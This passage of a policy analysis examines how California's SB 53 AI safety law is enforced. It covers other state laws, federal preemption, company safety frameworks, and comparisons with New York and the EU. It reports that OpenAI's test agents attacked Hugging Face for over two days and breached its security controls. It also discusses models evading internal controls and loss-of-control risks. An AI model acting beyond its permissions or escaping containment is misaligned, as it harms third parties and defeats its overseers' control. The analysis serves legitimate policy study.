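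Pusateri has a point about the industry, since the nonprofits behind the other suit also describe incidents involving Anthropic's models. If such failures are common, OpenAI can argue that its precautions were normal and that nobody yet knows how to contain these models reliably. But this could also help the state, because a company that knows its containment may fail has more reason to watch its agents closely, and OpenAI did not notice an attack that lasted more than two days.

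### What the older laws offer

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice can be unfair even if no other statute forbids it, and it can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state can therefore challenge how OpenAI ran its tests even if the company broke no promise. It also doesn't have to prove that the experimental models took more than 10^26 operations to train, or that the attack threatened a catastrophe.

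The Unfair Competition Law also allows injunctions, which SB 53's penalty section does not. Suppose a company keeps releasing models without the outside tests it promised in its framework. Under the penalty section, the attorney general can only seek money. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he could argue that each release is an unlawful practice because it violates SB 53, and ask a court to order the company to do the tests. He could use the same argument against a smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report, although SB 53 sets no penalty in that case.

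The company would seem to have a weak argument that the Legislature made the civil penalty the only remedy. The Act states that its duties add to those under other laws, and the penalty section reserves only the civil penalty to the attorney general.

The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law has long been $2,500 per violation, which is lower than under SB 53, but courts can find far more violations. In cases about deceptive statements, California courts have counted violations by the number of people or communications involved. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on false advertising, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. If OpenAI made one misleading statement about its test environments to 100,000 customers, a court that counted customers could impose up to $250 million. Under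 SB 53, the same statement might be a single violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

Private plaintiffs who have lost money or property because of the practice can also sue under the law. They can seek an injunction but not civil penalties. On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued under this law, naming Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. They could not have sued under SB 53's penalty section.

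Public nuisance covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people, such as polluting a river. The remedy is abatement, an order to remove the cause. This claim seems harder for the state to prove because the agents attacked particular organisations and most Californians noticed nothing. The state argues that the tests endanger anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet, but a court may hesitate to treat that risk as a nuisance until more people have been harmed.

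The disadvantage of these older laws is that their standards are vague. The state can prove a breach of the duty to comply with only the text of the framework and evidence that the company departed from it. To prove that OpenAI's testing was unfair, the state must persuade a judge that the precautions were inadequate, and OpenAI will bring experts to argue that they were reasonable. If the state wins, the judge may have to define adequate containment, which would set the kind of substantive safety standard that the Legislature left to the companies in SB 53.

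Bonta has another source of influence over OpenAI. When the company restructured in 2025, he obtained concessions that he said would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He has no such agreement with most other developers.

### Federal preemption

Congress could end enforcement of SB 53, because a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Office of Emergency Services may also let developers meet a comparable federal standard for incident reporting instead of California's. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53.

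Congress has considered broader preemption several times. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Bonta and 35 other attorneys general objected that November, and Congress passed the bill without it.

On 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Donald Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that it considered onerous, including any that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. He threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous laws.

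An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains enforceable unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. The First Amendment argument is the more serious threat to the statute, because most of its duties involve publishing or reporting something. A ruling against those duties could also undermine a company's duty to comply with its own framework, because a company that did not have to publish one could avoid making promises that the state could enforce.

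Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill, still before Congress in mid-November 2026, had not passed despite support from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. If a federal law sets only minimum requirements, SB 53 could continue alongside it. If it bars states from regulating the safety of frontier models, the attorney general could no longer enforce SB 53's duty to comply or seek the penalties attached to it. He might still be able to use the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, since they apply to every kind of business and Congress often spares such general laws. But OpenAI could argue that a state which uses them to dictate how it tests its models is regulating frontier AI.

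## Does the law make voluntary commitments enforceable?

Supporters of SB 53 often say it makes voluntary promises binding. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the Act an attempt to convert years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Senator Wiener's office said the industry's voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". His office later promoted SB 53 as a bill that "codifies these voluntary commitments".

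For the Act to do this, four things must be true:

1. The Act legally binds a company to its framework.
2. The framework contains promises definite enough to break.
3. The company cannot escape a promise by rewriting the framework.
4. Someone will detect a breach and impose a cost that matters to the company.

### Are companies bound by their frameworks?

SB 53 makes a developer's safety framework binding by requiring the developer to comply with it, and OpenAI did not dispute this when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of breaches. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, considers the Act's minimum requirements very low, because a company can adopt whatever safety plan it likes and change it later. But he treats those requirements as binding, and both of his group's complaints depend on their being so.

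Companies can choose which promises to place under the Act, so their existing voluntary commitments do not necessarily become enforceable. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalize practices the company already followed, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as the first example. Less than four months later, it designated a different document to comply with the Act and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The Act therefore gave Anthropic a second, enforceable set of commitments and left the original set much as it was.

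The second set arguably still matters. Before 2026 Anthropic had no statutory duty to follow any safety framework, and now it must follow one that covers all ten topics. The ban on false statements also gives the state some power over the voluntary policy. So the Act does bind companies, but only partly to the promises they had already made.

### Are the promises definite enough to break?

The Act sets no minimum for what a company must promise. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company could write that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The paper adds that the Act does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model it has already released.

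A company probably could not satisfy the Act with a framework that promises nothing, because the framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But the company could satisfy the Act with thresholds so high that no model would reach them for years.

The Act makes firm promises enforceable but does little to make loose ones enforceable, and the large developers have published frameworks that contain both. OpenAI, for example, commits to running certain evaluations before it deploys a model, and a court could decide from the company's records whether it ran them. OpenAI also promises to use risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and a court would find it much harder to decide whether the company had broken that promise.

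California may still be able to demand more precise frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state must make early, because they will shape how it manages AI risks for years. But no agency can approve or reject a framework, so the attorney general would have to sue over a vague one and persuade a judge that it did not really describe the company's approach.

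### Can a company rewrite its way out?

The Act lets companies drop their commitments but requires them to do it in public and give a reason, so Anthropic and ARI are both right about it. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that the law ensures companies cannot abandon their commitments "quietly" as models become more capable or competition intensifies. ARI objects that a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy.

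Whether publicity is enough depends on who is watching and whether the company cares. In 2026, Anthropic was open about dropping its voluntary commitment to pause development, while OpenAI did not explain why its new framework left out the disputed safeguards against misalignment. Oddly, publicity worked better in Anthropic's case, where the law did not require it.

A company that plans ahead can amend its framework to remove a promise before breaking it, but an amendment cannot excuse an earlier breach. The Act is therefore most useful against a company that breaks a promise under pressure, for instance by skipping a test to meet a release date.

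### Would anyone notice, and would it matter?

The case for SB 53 is weakest on verification. ARI points out that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI expects the state to act only in fairly egregious cases.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, raised the same concern at a hearing on 10 August 2026, saying, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Mission Local, which reported her remark, also reported that OpenAI limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to study how effective the company's safeguards had been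 or how well it had responded. They could therefore establish what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

Wiener now thinks the stricter bill, SB 1047, would have worked better, and told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the bill would also have let the state begin work on mandatory audits and required companies to take further measures against loss of control. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack, because an auditor visits once a year and OpenAI's agents found a flaw in a system that its own security staff had not noticed.

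Supporters can answer that the law can deter a company even if detection is uncertain. Any employee who works on catastrophic risk can report a breach, and the attorney general has shown that he will sue a leading developer, though he relied mainly on older laws. A suit also brings subpoenas and bad publicity, which may worry a company more than a $1 million penalty. This argument is reasonable for flagrant breaches but less convincing for a carelessly run test, because few people would know about it and the company could defend it as a matter of judgment.

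### A first step

Some scholars defend the Act mainly as a way to gather information. Ziosi and colleagues call it "a critical first step" and write that US regulation of advanced AI should not end with it. They also want California to build a community of independent assessors. Some of the contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the governor's working group, is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at the Office of Emergency Services.

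John Bailey takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

Some technology companies argued that AI legislation belonged at the federal level, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures*. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic links, and that Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had backed new political funds to oppose AI regulation. This opposition doesn't show whether the promises are enforceable, though companies would have had less reason to fight a law they expected to have no effect.

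Anthropic supported the bill partly because of competition, arguing that without the bill, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The Act helps with disclosure, since every large developer must publish the same kinds of information. It does less for safety, because a company with expensive safeguards still competes with rivals that have promised cheaper ones.

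### The incentive to promise less

If the state can punish only broken promises, a company can reduce its legal risk by making fewer of them. This would weaken the case for SB 53 both as a means of enforcement and as a source of evidence, because the public learns little from vague frameworks about how companies manage risk.

The penalty is too small to create much of this incentive by itself. Suppose a company is deciding whether to promise that outside experts will test every new model. It sees a 10% chance of skipping the test for a given model, and a 50% chance that the state will then prove the breach and win the maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $50,000 per model. That sum would hardly affect a large developer's decision about whether to make the promise or whether to keep it.

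If the Legislature raised the maximum to $100 million, the expected penalty would be $5 million. That would give the company more reason to run the test, but also more reason to leave the promise out of its framework. Higher penalties would therefore work best alongside a rule setting the minimum a company must promise.

California has tried this kind of law before. Its Online Privacy Protection Act, which took effect in 2004, requires commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. Many companies responded with long policies that reserved broad rights to use people's data, so they made few commitments that could be enforced. The attorney general did not sue under the law until 2012, when Delta Air Lines became the first defendant for lacking a policy in its mobile app. The courts dismissed the suit because federal airline law preempted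 the claim. The comparison is imperfect because researchers and watchdogs study every new framework from the few frontier developers, while almost nobody reads privacy policies.

That attention gives companies one reason to promise more than they must. A developer that published an obviously empty framework would invite criticism from its own researchers, whom competitors would gladly hire. Business customers may also ask about safety before they buy, though most probably care more about reliability and data security than about biological weapons. Because the law requires frameworks to cover ten topics, a company must say something about matters it might prefer to avoid, such as the risks of using its own models internally. Companies that sell in Europe must also meet more specific European requirements. If a company writes one document for both places, California may be able to enforce some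 of the detail written for Europe.

The frameworks of 2025 and 2026 give some support to both sides. After the Act made frameworks enforceable, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document for the Act and kept their more demanding policies out of that document, including OpenAI's promise to halt development. One would expect this if the companies wanted to limit their legal exposure.

Fear of SB 53's penalty cannot explain why Anthropic dropped its voluntary commitment to pause. Competition is a more likely cause, and it was already weakening developers' promises in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the Act. That month, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

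OpenAI also promised more in one respect, by adding risk tiers for loss of control, though European rules may deserve the credit for this.

Two companies are too few to show how strong the incentive is, and nobody can observe what they would have written without the Act. A better test would be to track the same promises through several years of revisions and compare large frontier developers with those below the revenue threshold. The first annual reviews under the Act are only now coming due.

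### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally left less to companies' discretion than SB 53 does. ARI preferred it to SB 53 because the bill that passed in 2025 required reasonable safeguards and prohibited companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that version, New York could have sued a company for inadequate safeguards even if the company had followed its own plan perfectly.

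Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to make it more like SB 53. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, no longer forbids releasing unreasonably risky models. It goes further than SB 53 in some ways. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers.

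Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. According to AEI, all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The European Union gives public officials a larger role. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

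| | California | New York, as amended | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether a framework is adequate | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, with a state office overseeing developers | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Outside assessment | The company describes its own approach | The company describes its own approach | The code requires it for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
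| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company that signs the European code still writes its own framework, but the code restricts its contents. The company must define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and it may not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. A company that chose thresholds only because they were unreachable would have to defend them to the AI Office, which receives the framework and can ask for changes.

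A company can skip outside assessment if its model is similar to one that it has already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. But the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

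European law weakens the incentive for companies to promise less, because promising too little can itself be a breach. But the system depends on officials who understand the technology well enough to challenge the companies. California's "trust but verify" approach relies on the companies' expertise instead.

### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law. It published the request on LinkedIn on 21 August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that the company wanted two changes:

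- Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.
- The Act would require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

The first change would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would not cover a model that destroyed another company's data without exposing anything confidential, or one that broke into OpenAI's own systems, though the second change might help prevent that. OpenAI's proposals would also leave companies free to decide what the rest of their frameworks promise.

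Some critics suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, argued that the cost of monitoring could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made a similar point in 2025 when it warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young companies often could not. It has also said that its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

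The charge has limited force, because start-ups are below the Act's revenue threshold and would be exempt from similar monitoring rules unless legislators applied them more widely. The burden would fall hardest on companies just above the threshold, which have far less money than OpenAI. Kimura himself accepted that the safeguards might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI.

OpenAI made its request ten days before the Legislature's session ended on 31 August. The Legislature did pass two bills on outside assessment in 2026, and Newsom signed both. Senator McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, described SB 813 as the first state framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. The other, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws should make it easier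 to find a credible assessor, but California still had to decide whether to require frontier developers to use one.

In his executive order of 18 September, Newsom asked agencies to recommend how the state could require independent verification of the frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). He also wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and he considered calling a special legislative session.

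The agencies' recommendations of 18 November go well beyond OpenAI's request. Under them, besides setting baseline standards and requiring independent testing, the state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's announcement. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

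Baseline standards would address the incentive to promise less, because a company could not set weaker standards in its framework or remove the baseline ones. Independent assessment would make breaches easier to detect if the assessors did not depend too heavily on the companies for work. None of the four main proposals raises the penalty, so a company that failed an assessment might still prefer paying it to complying, unless officials also used their power to shut the model down.

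The Legislature would have to pass a bill to put these proposals into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on one. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and must earn trust through "verification, not pinky promises".
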